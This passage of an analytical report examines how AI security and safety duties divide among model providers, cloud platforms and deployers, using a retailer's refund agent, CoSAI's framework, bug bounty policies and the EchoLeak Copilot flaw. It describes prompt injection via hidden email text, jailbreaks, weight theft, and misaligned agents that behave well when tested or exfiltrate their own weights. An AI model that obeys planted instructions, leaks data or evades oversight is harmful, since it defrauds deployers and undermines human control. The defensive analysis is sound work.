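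Khlaaf adds that AI developers use "red teaming" too loosely. In cybersecurity, it means staging an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. Probing a model for harmful answers doesn't test this. In the poison case, a real red team exercise would also check whether the company notices the customer's repeated attempts and suspends the account.

A definition of security based on intent is hard to apply here because the company can't see what the customer intends. A novelist, a bored teenager and a poisoner could all type the same role-play prompt and get the same answer. Qi and colleagues acknowledge this grey area, noting that casual users sometimes enter adversarial text out of curiosity or for fun. Intent may affect what the company does about the customer afterwards, but it doesn't help decide which team should have tested the model.

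Practitioners don't keep the labels apart either. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025), one expert, Sestito, counts keeping nuclear secrets out of models as part of AI safety, though protecting secrets is security by the traditional definition. Keeping secrets out works under either label, because a jailbreak can't extract a secret that the model never learned and can't work out.

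### Theft of model weights

A model's weights are its trained parameters, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's permission. Google's SAIF compares such copying to stealing code and gives the example of Meta's Llama model, which someone leaked online. It lists intellectual property, security and privacy as the concerns.

In a frontier safety framework, theft also matters because, as Google DeepMind notes, access to a model's weights may allow someone to remove its safeguards. A thief who runs the model on private computers can train away its refusals, and the developer can no longer monitor requests or suspend accounts. Most of a developer's other safeguards against misuse therefore depend on keeping the weights secure.

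The usual scale for protecting model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, the security company that co-wrote the report, it identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each. The report defines five security levels, each meant to stop attackers of a certain strength. Google DeepMind added a level between the second and third, and recommends levels for the dangerous capabilities in its framework.

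| Level | Attackers it should stop | What Google DeepMind recommends it for |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Nothing |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for opportunities | Nothing by itself, but it is the basis of SL2+ |
| SL2+ (Google's addition) | SL2 attackers, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced groups that aren't states | Critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation |
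| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Substantially faster AI research |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state-level hacking organisations | Automating the work of any AI research team |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations | Nothing |

The measures for SL2+ may include background checks, isolated environments for processing untrusted inputs, and round-the-clock incident response. These are ordinary security measures, but which level to choose depends on how much harm the model could do if stolen, which is a safety question. A security team could explain how to stop a crime syndicate, but it would need the safety assessment to know whether the cost is justified.

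Google DeepMind recommends only SL2+ for models that could help with weapons, partly because the people such a model would help most have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it at the next level up. This reasoning is open to challenge because the thief and the eventual user may be different people. A well-resourced group could steal the weights and publish them, which would let anyone with suitable computers use the model.

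The levels are also less binding than they look. Nevo and colleagues warn that their suggested measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Google DeepMind adopts the goals of each level but not the specific measures, and it may accept weaker security than it recommends if that matches what other companies apply to similar models. Saying that a model has "SL3 security" therefore does not replace an audit.

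Others are trying to turn the highest level into something an organisation can check. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a practical example of integration because it adapts NIST's general security catalogue to protect frontier models, through an overlay of 43 controls in 10 families. Its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, because they take years to prepare, and it aims for SL5 protection by 2028 or 2029. The project has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

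Like model weights, the techniques behind AI progress are worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to these techniques and identifies 44 ways to attack them. A thief has to copy a large file to get the weights, but may learn a valuable technique from a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

None of this would prevent the fraudulent refund, because the hidden paragraph in the retailer's email would work just as well even if the developer had protected its weights from every foreign intelligence service.

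### Harm without an attacker

Google DeepMind expects its security measures to also protect against a model stealing its own weights. Such a model would be a kind of insider, with no attacker directing it. Google DeepMind admits that RAND didn't design its security levels for the risks of AI research and misalignment, but calls them the most useful reference available.

Harm without an attacker is usually much more ordinary, as when the retailer's agent refunds the wrong order. SAIF classes this as a rogue action and makes model consumers responsible for it. Frontier safety frameworks instead make the developer responsible for misaligned behaviour. Google DeepMind's safeguards include alignment training, monitoring and limits on what the model can do. Google publishes both SAIF and DeepMind's framework, so the difference in who is responsible needs an explanation.

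A simple formula shows how the work could divide. The retailer's expected monthly loss from accidental refunds is

*N* × *p* × *q* × *d*,

where *N* is the number of refunds the agent proposes, *p* is the share it gets wrong, *q* is the share of those errors that pass the retailer's checks, and *d* is the average loss from each. With 10,000 refunds, an error rate of 1%, checks that miss 20% of errors and an average loss of $40, the retailer loses $800 a month. The developer could halve this by training a more accurate model, and the retailer could halve it by improving its checks. If a new model makes twice as many mistakes, the loss doubles even though the retailer did nothing wrong.

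SAIF's label fits *q* and *d*, which depend on the application. It fits *p* less well, because the retailer can write better instructions but can't retrain a rented model.

The formula also assumes that errors don't adapt to the checks. That is true of a misread order number, but a misaligned model might look for a way past the payment function. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "agentic insider threat" for an agent that learned a wrong goal in training and behaves well whenever someone is testing it. The survey argues that lists organised by type of attack misclassify this threat because it has no outside adversary.

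The survey also concludes that no test before release can detect such an agent. This is true by definition, because the survey counts only agents that behave correctly under evaluation. Real models may be less consistent, so a good test might catch one that has learned a wrong goal. The survey's advice to monitor agents continuously in use is still sensible, and it gives the deployer a role, because the deployer often has the best view of what the agent is doing.

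*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) goes further and urges government agencies to treat the models they deploy as potential insiders. The US definition of insider risk covers harm that someone does "wittingly or unwittingly", so an agency doesn't have to decide whether a model meant to leak a document. The paper recommends adversarial tests in the setting where the agency will use the model, continuous monitoring, and controls that hold even if a misaligned model gets past both.

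The paper calls the risk from AI agents "functionally indistinguishable" from that of human staff, which is an exaggeration. An agency can interview employees, and the threat of prison may deter them. Copies of a model with the same flaw can also work in many offices at once. But the comparison is right about access, since an AI agent with permission to read secret files can leak them, whatever the reason. The paper also acknowledges that misbehaviour in artificial tests doesn't necessarily mean a model will misbehave in use.

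The two Google documents mostly cover different parts of the risk, but leave some of it between them.

| Harmful action | SAIF | Google DeepMind's framework | Who can reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent refunds the wrong order | Consumer | Outside its scope | The developer by improving the model, the retailer with checks and limits |
| The agent ignores a refund limit to finish its task | Consumer | Normally outside its scope, because the harm is too small | The same two parties |
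| A model evades oversight and seriously undermines human control | Consumer, if it acts through an agent's tools | Developer | Mainly the developer, with monitoring by deployers |

The assignments in the last row are compatible, because a deployer can restrict an agent's access while the developer works on the model's goals. The gap is in the first two rows, where the harm is too small for the frontier framework and SAIF assigns the risk only to consumers. Neither document makes the developer responsible for reducing a model's everyday errors. Developers have commercial reasons to reduce them anyway, and some publish error rates, as OpenAI did for unauthorised transactions. But a retailer that wants a promise about the error rate will have to get it from a contract or another standard.

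Google could close part of the gap by listing both creators and consumers as responsible for addressing rogue actions, as it already does for prompt injection. The retailer would still have to limit what its agent can do, and the developer would be explicitly responsible for some of the work on mistakes that begin in the model.

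## How shared responsibility models divide the work

Google's two labels, creator and consumer, only partly settle how the retailer, the AI company and any cloud company should split the work on a refund agent. Shared responsibility models divide it more finely, using a table that assigns each part of a system to its provider, its customer or both. Cloud companies first drew up such tables for ordinary computing, and the AI versions follow the same pattern.

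### The cloud model

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is responsible for security "of" the cloud, and its customers are responsible for security "in" the cloud. The division depends on the service. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, a customer that rents a virtual server must update its operating system, maintain its installed software and configure its firewall. A customer that uses Amazon's S3 storage service leaves the operating system to AWS but still has to manage its own data, including encryption and access.

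The industry sorts these services into three types. Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is rented computing, platform as a service (PaaS) is a set of managed tools for building applications, and software as a service (SaaS) is a finished application. Customers are responsible for the most under IaaS and the least under SaaS, but they always keep some responsibility. Microsoft, for example, leaves customers responsible for their data, devices, accounts and access management under all three.

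AWS uses the term "shared controls" for duties that both the provider and the customer have, with each handling its own part of the system. For example, AWS patches its infrastructure, and the customer patches its own operating system and applications. If an attacker gets in through an unpatched application on a rented server, it is fairly easy to establish whose application it was.

ISACA's *The Shared Responsibility Model for Responsible AI* argues for applying this approach to AI. It compares the model provider to a car manufacturer, the AI platform to a dealership and the user to a driver, who is ultimately responsible for how the car is driven. The analogy fits an employee who pastes a chatbot's invented figure into a report. It fits the refund theft less well, because the retailer's AI followed a stranger's instructions, and a driver would expect the manufacturer to recall a car that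 did that.

### Where AI strains the analogy

A storage company can promise that a file will stay private unless its owner shares it, but no model provider can promise as firmly how its model will handle hidden instructions. As AWS acknowledges, nobody can predict or guarantee what the language model inside an agent will decide. The retailer might run the thief's email through its agent twice and see the refund go out only once. This inconsistency makes it harder to work out afterwards whose part failed.

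Users also affect the behaviour of an AI system more than that of ordinary software. Microsoft notes that the output depends heavily on user input rather than on the application's designers. AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* warns that false information from one user can also affect an agent's work for others if the agent has a memory, so an email that arrived last month could cause a bad refund today.

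The model behind a product can also change after the product is finished. AWS's *Securing generative AI* describes released models as versioned and static. That may be true of the parameters, but a customer also depends on the provider's filters and on which model answers, as the substitution of Opus 4.8 for Fable 5.1 showed. In *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, Chuvala, a practitioner who uses Claude in production, warns that a model's behaviour can change between minor releases. He recommends a contract clause that requires the provider to announce any change that could affect the customer's own tests.

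A responsibility table that was right when the retailer signed its contract may be wrong a year later, because platforms change too. Microsoft will retire its "classic" agents on 31 March 2027, and customers who built on them will have to move. A provider can also add to the customer's duties. In *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock*, Securosis accepted that customers were responsible for configuring new data-retention settings on Bedrock, the AWS service that gives them access to models from several companies, but complained that AWS had introduced the settings without warning.

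The analogy is weakest for prompt injection. AWS's *Prompt injection security* compares it to SQL injection and makes customers responsible for preventing it, just as they must prevent SQL injection in applications that use Amazon's databases. But parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection, and, as David C argued, language models have no equivalent. AWS's recommended practices for Bedrock include parameterised queries. These would protect a database behind the retailer's agent, but they wouldn't stop the model from following the instructions in the email.

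Holding customers responsible for a flaw is fair when they can prevent it, but less fair when the flaw is in a model they can't retrain. AWS could reply that it can't retrain most of the models on Bedrock either, because other companies made them. That is a good defence of AWS, but it also shows that a table dividing responsibility between only the cloud company and the customer leaves out the model developer.

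### CoSAI's layers, roles and operating models

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) wanted a table that included that party. Its governing board approved the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) on 26 May 2026. CoSAI's announcement (2026) lists Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM among the contributors. Several of these companies have a commercial interest in how the framework divides responsibility, though their interests are not all the same.

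The framework has five layers. For each one, CoSAI names the accountable parties and the evidence that should show they did their part.

| Layer | What it covers | Accountable party | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Business decisions, regulation and acceptable risk | Deployer | AI policy, risk register, training records |
| Information | Data, and who or what may use it | Deployer and model provider | Privacy assessments, records of where data came from |
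| Application | The product built on the model, including agents | Application developer and agent platform provider | Safety tests, tests of human override, agent logs |
| Platform | The service that hosts and runs the model | Cloud or platform provider and model provider | Independent security audits, filter settings |
| Model provider | Training and supply of the model | Model provider | Model cards, red team reports, training data documents |

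A system card is thus evidence for the bottom layer. CoSAI also expects model providers to supply red team results, but it doesn't set a minimum score, so a provider whose model failed most injection tests could still submit complete documentation.

Besides the layers, there are eight roles: model provider, data provider, platform provider, model serving (running the software that answers requests), agent platform provider, application developer, user, and governance (the people who set and enforce an organisation's rules for AI). In the retailer's case, the AI company trains and serves the model, and the retailer fills the application developer and governance roles.

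CoSAI then adapts the three types of cloud service and adds one for agents, which gives four operating models:

- **AI-SaaS** is a finished application such as ChatGPT.
- **AI-PaaS** is a managed platform such as Bedrock, on which customers build their own applications.
- **Agent-PaaS** is a platform for building and running agents, such as CrewAI Enterprise.
- **IaaS** is rented computing on which the customer runs a model itself.

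The retailer built its own agent on a rented model, so it uses AI-PaaS. If it ran the agent on a specialist vendor's platform, it would use Agent-PaaS, and the table would include another company.

The operating model can also change who has to give the retailer evidence. Chuvala points out that a customer who rents Claude directly gets both the model and the hosting from Anthropic. If the customer uses Claude through Bedrock, AWS becomes accountable for the platform while Anthropic remains accountable for the model. The retailer would then have to ask two companies for documents, even though the model is the same.

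### One prompt injection, four parties

CoSAI's main example is a prompt injection that gets past the safeguards of a customer-facing chatbot and exposes personal data from a connected database. Four parties answer for different parts of it:

- The model provider answers for how vulnerable the model is to prompt injection, and its model card should list the weaknesses it knows of.
- The platform provider answers for protections in the infrastructure, such as keeping customers' processes apart, that limit how far the damage spreads.
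- The application developer answers for input checks, safeguards and the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The deployer answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could reach and having a plan for incidents.

CoSAI wants this to focus attention on which layer's controls failed and who has to repair them, rather than on whose fault the incident is. The example improves on the two-party table, mainly because it assigns some responsibility to the model provider.

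But every current language model is susceptible to prompt injection, so it's unclear what a provider must do to fulfill this duty. If documenting the weakness is enough, the duty is easy to meet. If the provider has to reduce the weakness, somebody must decide by how much.

An incident can also happen when every layer's controls work as intended. In the earlier example of the one-percent model with a permission check, about one hostile email in 2,000 leads to stolen money even though the provider published the correct rate and the check performed as designed. Someone had accepted the remaining risk, or should have decided whether to accept it. CoSAI's governance role includes setting acceptable levels of risk, which suggests that the decision was the deployer's.

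### The refund agent

The next table applies CoSAI's approach to the refund agent. In this example, the retailer runs the agent on a vendor's agent platform and a cloud company hosts the model, so that the table covers all the main parties.

| Activity | Accountable party | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to resist hidden instructions and reporting how often it fails | AI company | System card, red team report |
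| Keeping the retailer's data and processes apart from other customers' | Cloud company | Independent security audit |
| Supplying permission controls and a way to stop the agent | Agent platform vendor | Results of stop tests |
| Limiting refunds to the card that paid for the order | Retailer's engineers | A test in which the payment function rejects other accounts |
| Retesting the agent when the model changes | Retailer's engineers | Dated test results |
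| Setting the largest refund the agent can issue alone | Retailer's management | Signed policy |
| Detecting thefts and stopping the agent | Retailer's management | Incident plan, logs |
| Accepting the risk that remains | Retailer's management | Entry in the risk register |

The retailer is responsible for five of the eight activities. The work is divided more evenly than that count suggests, because training the model to resist hidden instructions is a single activity that may take more effort than the other seven combined. The retailer also controls the easiest remedy, the card rule, but it can't tell on its own whether the AI company has trained the model properly.

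An appendix to CoSAI's framework would change some of these assignments. It lists types of prompt and who is responsible for the state of each. On a managed platform, the customer (here, the retailer) is responsible for user input, but responsibility for retrieved documents is shared. The thief's email could be either, so the assignment would depend on how the same text reaches the agent. It looks like user input if the thief types it into a support form, but more like a retrieved document if the agent fetches it from a mailbox.

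The same appendix makes the agent platform provider responsible for tool-calling prompts, which tell a model how to use its tools. But the retailer wrote the refund function, and probably the description of it that the model reads, so it would be odd to hold the vendor responsible for that text. Elsewhere the framework makes the application developer accountable for plugins and data connections, which seems to fit this case better. A retailer that relies on the framework should write down which of the two assignments it is using.

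### Accountability and autonomy

CoSAI also moves accountability as agents become more independent. It uses six levels, adapted from the scale for self-driving cars.

| Level | What people do | Who answers for the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Carry out every action themselves | User or deployer |
| 1 | Start each action | User or deployer |
| 2 | Approve the agent's plan | Application developer |
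| 3 | Watch the agent work | Application developer |
| 4 | Deal with exceptions | Application developer and agent platform provider |
| 5 | Review what happened afterwards | Application developer and agent platform provider |

The evidence requirements also grow at higher levels. At levels 2 and 3, organisations have to test every quarter that a person can override the agent. At levels 4 and 5, they have to test the stop mechanism monthly or after each deployment. For level 5, CoSAI also recommends continuous monitoring, red-team attacks at least once a quarter, and contracts that make the agent platform provider accountable for the agent's decisions.

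Accountability shifts because someone who approves every action can reasonably answer for it, while someone who sees only the exceptions depends on the people who built the agent and its limits. But the retailer chooses the level. If its staff approve each refund plan, the agent is at level 2. If the retailer then saves money by having them review only exceptions, the agent moves to level 4, and the platform vendor shares accountability for a risk that the retailer increased. CoSAI limits this problem by keeping the deployer accountable for the agent's boundaries and for deciding when a person must step in. A vendor would still be wise to ask how its customers supervise their agents.

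An agent's level of autonomy is also a poor guide to its danger by itself. CoSAI's example of a level 4 agent produces scheduled reports, and it can do much less harm than a level 2 agent whose tired supervisor approves $5,000 refunds. AWS deals with this by separating agency (what an agent has permission to do) from autonomy (how freely it can act without a person). Capping refunds at $20 reduces the refund agent's agency without changing its autonomy.

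AWS combines the two in four "scopes", which it illustrates with an agent that arranges meetings. In Scope 1 the agent only finds free times. In Scope 2 it asks before sending an invitation. In Scope 3 someone gives it the task, and it books the meeting without asking. In Scope 4 it detects from a meeting summary that people agreed to meet again, and books the time without a request. The refund agent probably belongs in Scope 4, because each incoming email triggers it, though the retailer could argue for Scope 3, since a person wrote the email.

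An agent's scope determines which protections it needs, but not which company provides them. The protections fall into six areas, including identity, logging and limits on the agent's actions. For example, a Scope 2 agent needs secure approvals, while a Scope 4 agent needs automated containment. AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which covers the company's agent platform, keeps the usual division of responsibility, in which AWS secures the cloud itself and the customer secures what it runs there. A more autonomous agent therefore mostly gives the customer more to do under AWS's approach, whereas under CoSAI's framework it adds another party to share the responsibility.

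### Is there exactly one accountable party?

CoSAI's central principle is that each activity should have "exactly one accountable party". That party must answer for the result, though several others may do the work. Chuvala reads the principle strictly and holds that "shared" is never a valid final answer.

It is sensible to make only one party accountable for each task, because if two companies both answer for stopping a runaway agent, each may wait for the other. CoSAI follows this principle in its detailed tables, which assign components such as content filtering, integration security and computing infrastructure. Each of the 17 rows has exactly one accountable party.

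Other parts of the framework are inconsistent with it. The layer evidence table lists two accountable parties for three of the five layers. At autonomy levels 4 and 5, the agent platform provider has "shared accountability" with the application developer for the agent's behaviour. In the matrix of the five layers and four operating models, 11 of the customer's 20 cells are marked "Shared".

All 20 of the provider's cells in that matrix read "Provider-managed", which CoSAI defines to mean that the provider owns and operates the layer. Seven of the matching customer cells read "Customer-owned", which means that the customer is fully accountable and the provider offers no default controls. If the matrix is taken literally, a retailer that runs a downloaded model on rented servers is fully accountable for an application that the cloud company owns and operates. The appendix gives a more plausible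 division, in which the customer owns the application and the provider manages the infrastructure and access system beneath it. The matrix is therefore a poor basis for a contract unless the detailed tables accompany it.

Many of the conflicts disappear if the activities are split into smaller ones. CoSAI defines "shared" as two parties having defined, complementary obligations, much as AWS does for patching, so a cell marked "Shared" may only be a division of work that nobody has written out yet. Chuvala gives the example of a product that runs on one company's platform and calls a model hosted by another. "Platform uptime" has two accountable parties, but "uptime of the application's platform" and "availability of the model" have one each. The most direct contradiction, shared accountability for an agent's behaviour, can be resolved the same way. The vendor can be accountable for whether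 the stop button works, and the developer for which tools the agent can use.

Responsibility for small activities can still overlap. CoSAI gives each row one accountable party, with the model provider accountable for "content filtering and moderation" and the application developer for "application safety systems". A filter that the retailer puts in front of the model to catch hidden instructions could fall under either row, so both parties could be accountable for it.

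More detailed tables also don't guarantee that each control has a single owner. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is much more detailed than CoSAI's framework. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* counted 243 controls, some of which the matrix still marks as shared. Version 1.1 includes 13 controls for model security alone, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026). The Alliance's separate guidelines for each role help a company find its own duties, but someone still has to check that the duties of different companies fit together.

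The number of places where activities might not fit together grows quickly as activities are added. Among *n* activities there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the eight activities in the refund table have 28 and the 243 controls have 29,403. In most pairs, neither activity affects the other, but in a few it does. Suppose the AI company updates its model, and the new version follows a style of hidden instruction that the old one ignored and the retailer's filter misses. Even if the update is an improvement overall and the filter works as before, the two together are less safe. The refund table covers this case only because someone thought to include a row for retesting after a change.

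Dividing the work into smaller tasks can settle who does each one, but not who is accountable for the combined result. For the refund agent, one company must also be accountable for ensuring that no stranger gets the retailer's money. The retailer is the natural choice because it alone sees the whole system and can switch the agent off. It can do this job properly only if the other companies tell it about weaknesses and changes, so informing the retailer should also be an activity with its own accountable party.

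CoSAI expressly leaves liability, enforcement and remedies to law, contracts and governance policy, so even a perfect table of responsibilities would not make anyone liable. CoSAI recommends that organisations cover these matters in the contract at each boundary between layers.

### Where Microsoft and Amazon differ

Microsoft's shared responsibility model for AI has platform, application and usage layers. As in the cloud, the division of responsibility depends on the type of service. *AI security and Zero Trust* says that a customer who builds on Microsoft's platform is responsible for securing the custom application and its use. Amazon has no comparable table for AI, and CoSAI noted in May that AWS hadn't published an AI shared responsibility model. AWS (2026) says its two matrices define a project's security scope and an agent's autonomy and agency. AWS instead sets out who is responsible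 for what in its general cloud model and product documentation.

| Question | CoSAI | Microsoft | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for prompt injection? | The model provider for the model's weakness, others for the defences around it | The customer for mitigating the risk, with Microsoft providing safeguards on the platform | The customer |
| Who answers for fine-tuning? | The model provider, though the application developer does the work | Microsoft and the customer share the responsibility on its platform service | The customer takes on more than it would with an unmodified model |
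| What changes when an agent becomes more autonomous? | The agent platform provider shares accountability at the top levels | Not part of its three-layer model | The agent needs more controls |

CoSAI divides responsibility for prompt injection better than Microsoft does, because it gives some of it to the only party that can retrain the model. Microsoft comes close in practice, since it accepts that the platform needs a safety system to filter harmful inputs, including jailbreaks. But it also says that customers remain accountable for mitigating prompt injection risks, and it makes no exception for finished products. For its Copilot products, Microsoft takes operational responsibility for the whole application stack, including the safety systems. A company that subscribes to Copilot can restrict which files Copilot reads and train its staff, but it can't rewrite those safety systems. Microsoft's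 two statements are compatible only if the customer's duty is limited to its own settings and data.

AWS handles fine-tuning better than CoSAI does. Its earlier matrix sorts projects into five scopes by how much the customer owns, from using a public chatbot to training a model from scratch. A support chatbot built on Claude through Bedrock is in Scope 3, and fine-tuning the model moves the project to Scope 4. AWS warns that a fine-tuned model may reveal its training data to anyone allowed to use it, so the customer should treat the model as being as sensitive as the most sensitive data it was trained on. If the retailer fine-tunes a model on old customer emails, CoSAI's table would make the AI company accountable for the result, even though that company may not know what the emails contain.

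Microsoft's *AI security best practices* lists the company's separate responsibility model for agents alongside the three-layer one. The retailer should also check what any management product does. Agent 365, for instance, provides identities, policies and monitoring for agents, but Microsoft says it doesn't enforce how they behave while running. It could help the retailer keep track of its refund agent, but the payment function would still have to reject the refund.

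### Do the tables help in an incident?

CoSAI claims that clear accountability "eliminates finger-pointing during incidents" and speeds up vendors' responses, but it offers no incident data for either claim. No published study appears to compare how companies with and without a responsibility table handled an AI incident. This is not surprising, since the framework is only about six months old. AWS and Microsoft have used responsibility tables in the cloud for much longer, but their explanations of them don't include such a comparison either.

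The incidents CoSAI cites show that companies have problems, but they don't show that a table of responsibilities would have solved them. Its announcement mentions Air Canada, which lost a court case after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares. CoSAI says nobody at the airline was clearly responsible for deciding what the chatbot could promise. That may be true, but the loss in court doesn't establish it, and a well-organised company can also deploy a bad chatbot.

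The table should still bring some benefit. If the retailer has decided in advance who can switch off the agent, it won't have to work that out while the agent is paying out money. CoSAI's sample plan for human intervention gives an incident commander about ten seconds to halt an agent after a safety violation. That is probably too slow for a refund, because the payment may already have gone through. A limit in the payment function would help more, and the table would make a particular engineer responsible for building it.

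CoSAI's plan for adopting the framework doesn't measure whether it speeds up the response to an incident. In the first month, an organisation succeeds if it maps all its AI systems to the layers, sorts its vendors by role and documents the gaps. It could do all this and respond to a theft no faster than before. The plan also calls for tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imaginary incident, and these could provide a simple test. The retailer could give two teams the same fraudulent refund to handle, provide only one team with the table, and time how long each takes to stop the agent and agree on who must fix what.

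## Disputed cases: prompt injection, jailbreaks and unsafe defaults

A responsibility table can make a model provider accountable for how vulnerable its model is to hidden instructions, but the provider may not accept that responsibility. The flaws that companies invite outsiders to report are a good indication of what they do accept. A vulnerability disclosure policy explains how researchers can report a security flaw and which kinds the company will consider. A bug bounty adds a cash reward for valid reports.

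### Which flaws count

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors from product lists by the market research firm Gartner and left out companies that had only put a chatbot on their website. They searched company websites, bug bounty platforms and the files in which websites publish security contacts, and found a policy or at least a contact address for 168 vendors. The other 96 (36%) had no public disclosure channel.

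Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers split the AI passages into 422 units and recorded which flaws each vendor would consider. The table shows some of the results. The counts are small because most vendors mentioned only a few kinds of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Times eligible | Times ruled out | Share eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data that belongs to someone else | 9 | 0 | 100% |
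| Actions without proper authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model, for instance by collecting its answers) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (made-up facts) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Vendors more readily accept a flaw that breaks a familiar security rule, such as one customer seeing another's data, than one that consists of the model behaving badly. An email that makes an assistant leak files could be classed as either "data access" or "prompt injection", so a researcher is better off reporting the leak first and the injection second.

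Model extraction is an exception, because vendors nearly always accept it although it is specific to AI. Piao and colleagues think this is because it puts the vendor's intellectual property at risk. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public AI incidents they examined, but only 5% of vendors let people report such problems as vulnerabilities. The 41% figure probably overstates the share of these harms, since the database depends heavily on news coverage and a quiet data leak may never reach the press.

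Eight vendors ruled flaws out because they wanted more evidence of real impact, seven because they considered the behaviour normal for a model, and five because they said researchers couldn't reproduce the flaws reliably. Two said they had no way to patch them. This last reason is awkward for a bug bounty, which normally pays people to find flaws that the company can then fix.

A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept reports of AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has such a policy but has patched a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code. Another 49 vendors with no AI rules use bounty platforms whose forms include AI flaws as a category. Researchers can therefore file a report with these vendors, but they can't know beforehand whether the vendor will accept it as valid.

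### What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would pay for

In 2025, the three companies had different rules for problems with their models. Google had a separate reward programme for reports of abuse of its products. It excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. The first reason makes sense for security, since no other customer loses data. It makes less sense for safety, because a customer who learns to make a poison can harm people outside the session.

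OpenAI excluded problems with model behaviour from its bug bounty and sent them to a separate, unpaid channel. It argued that such issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Anthropic, by contrast, asked for reports on the safety of its Claude models and expanded its bounty to cover the safeguards around them. A company can therefore pay for jailbreaks even though it cannot fully prevent them, presumably because it learns from each one where to improve.

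Researchers should check the current rules before relying on any of this. Piao and colleagues found 205 AI-related policy changes across 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025, most of them recent. Of the 33 bounties they found with published rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for ordinary flaws, nine paid more and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the most serious ordinary flaw.

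A researcher might find that hidden text in an email can make a retailer's AI agent redirect refunds. This attack seems to qualify under at least one policy in the study, which accepts attacks in which a model's output changes a victim's account or data. But the agent belongs to the retailer, which may have no disclosure policy. The model provider could say that it didn't build the payment function, and the retailer could say that it can't retrain the model. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies with AI applications either forward such reports to the model provider or tell researchers which models they use.

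### Who should fix prompt injection?

The provider argues that the deployer should limit the damage from prompt injection, because nobody can completely fix it inside a model and the deployer chooses which data an agent reads and what the agent may do.

The claim that no complete fix exists for today's models is well supported. Piao and colleagues take statements like OpenAI's as a sign that vendors are knowingly selling products they can't fully repair, but add that ordinary software has much the same history. An incomplete fix can still be valuable. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was much harder to hijack than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's customers couldn't have made that improvement themselves.

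The claim about data and permissions is true of the retailer, whose engineers connected the refund function. It is only partly true of a finished product such as Microsoft's Copilot, because Microsoft decides how Copilot retrieves files and displays answers, and which settings are on by default.

If both claims hold, the deployer should limit the damage. But that is no reason for the provider to stop improving the model, because a limit on refunds and a more resistant model both reduce the expected loss.

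Deployers can reply that the provider should do most to address these problems, because only the provider can change the model, one fix protects every customer, and deployers don't know enough about the model to judge its risks.

The retailer can't change a rented model, but it can add filters or switch providers. If it ran a downloaded model, it could also retrain the model.

The claim that one fix protects everyone is strongest for ordinary software, where a patch can correct the same flaw in every copy. Training is less predictable, and a model that has learned to resist hidden instructions in web pages may still follow them in emails. Customers who stay on the old version also get no benefit. A central change can also spread a new weakness, as happened when Anthropic's cybersecurity filters passed coding tasks to a model that was easier to hijack.

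Deployers lack information about the model's training, unpublished test results and recent changes, while the provider usually doesn't know what the retailer's refund function can do or how much money it can move. This is a better reason for them to share information than for either to take over the whole job.

### EchoLeak, a flaw that Microsoft fixed

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for Microsoft's office software. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot might retrieve the email along with internal files, follow the instructions and leak confidential data to the outsider's server. The employee didn't have to click on anything.

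The security company Aim Security built a working demonstration of the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately. According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), Microsoft began repairs in the spring and completed a fix on its own servers in May. Microsoft published an advisory on 11 June. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft classified the flaw as critical and told customers they didn't need to do anything. Windows Central reported that there was no evidence that attackers had used it.

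Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete data leak in a production AI system. Willison, in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, describes it as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. The more novel part was that data could leak without a click. The case was "real-world" in that it involved a real product, but there were no known victims.

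Willison attributes attacks of this kind to a combination of private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. Microsoft could therefore fix the flaw in the product by limiting parts of this combination, even though the model remained vulnerable to hidden instructions. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that remove certain links and images from incoming emails, and options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts.

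Customers could have reduced the possible loss by limiting the files that each employee, and therefore Copilot, could read, but they couldn't have repaired Copilot's handling of links. This case supports the deployers' side quite strongly, since one company made the repair and every customer got it without installing anything.

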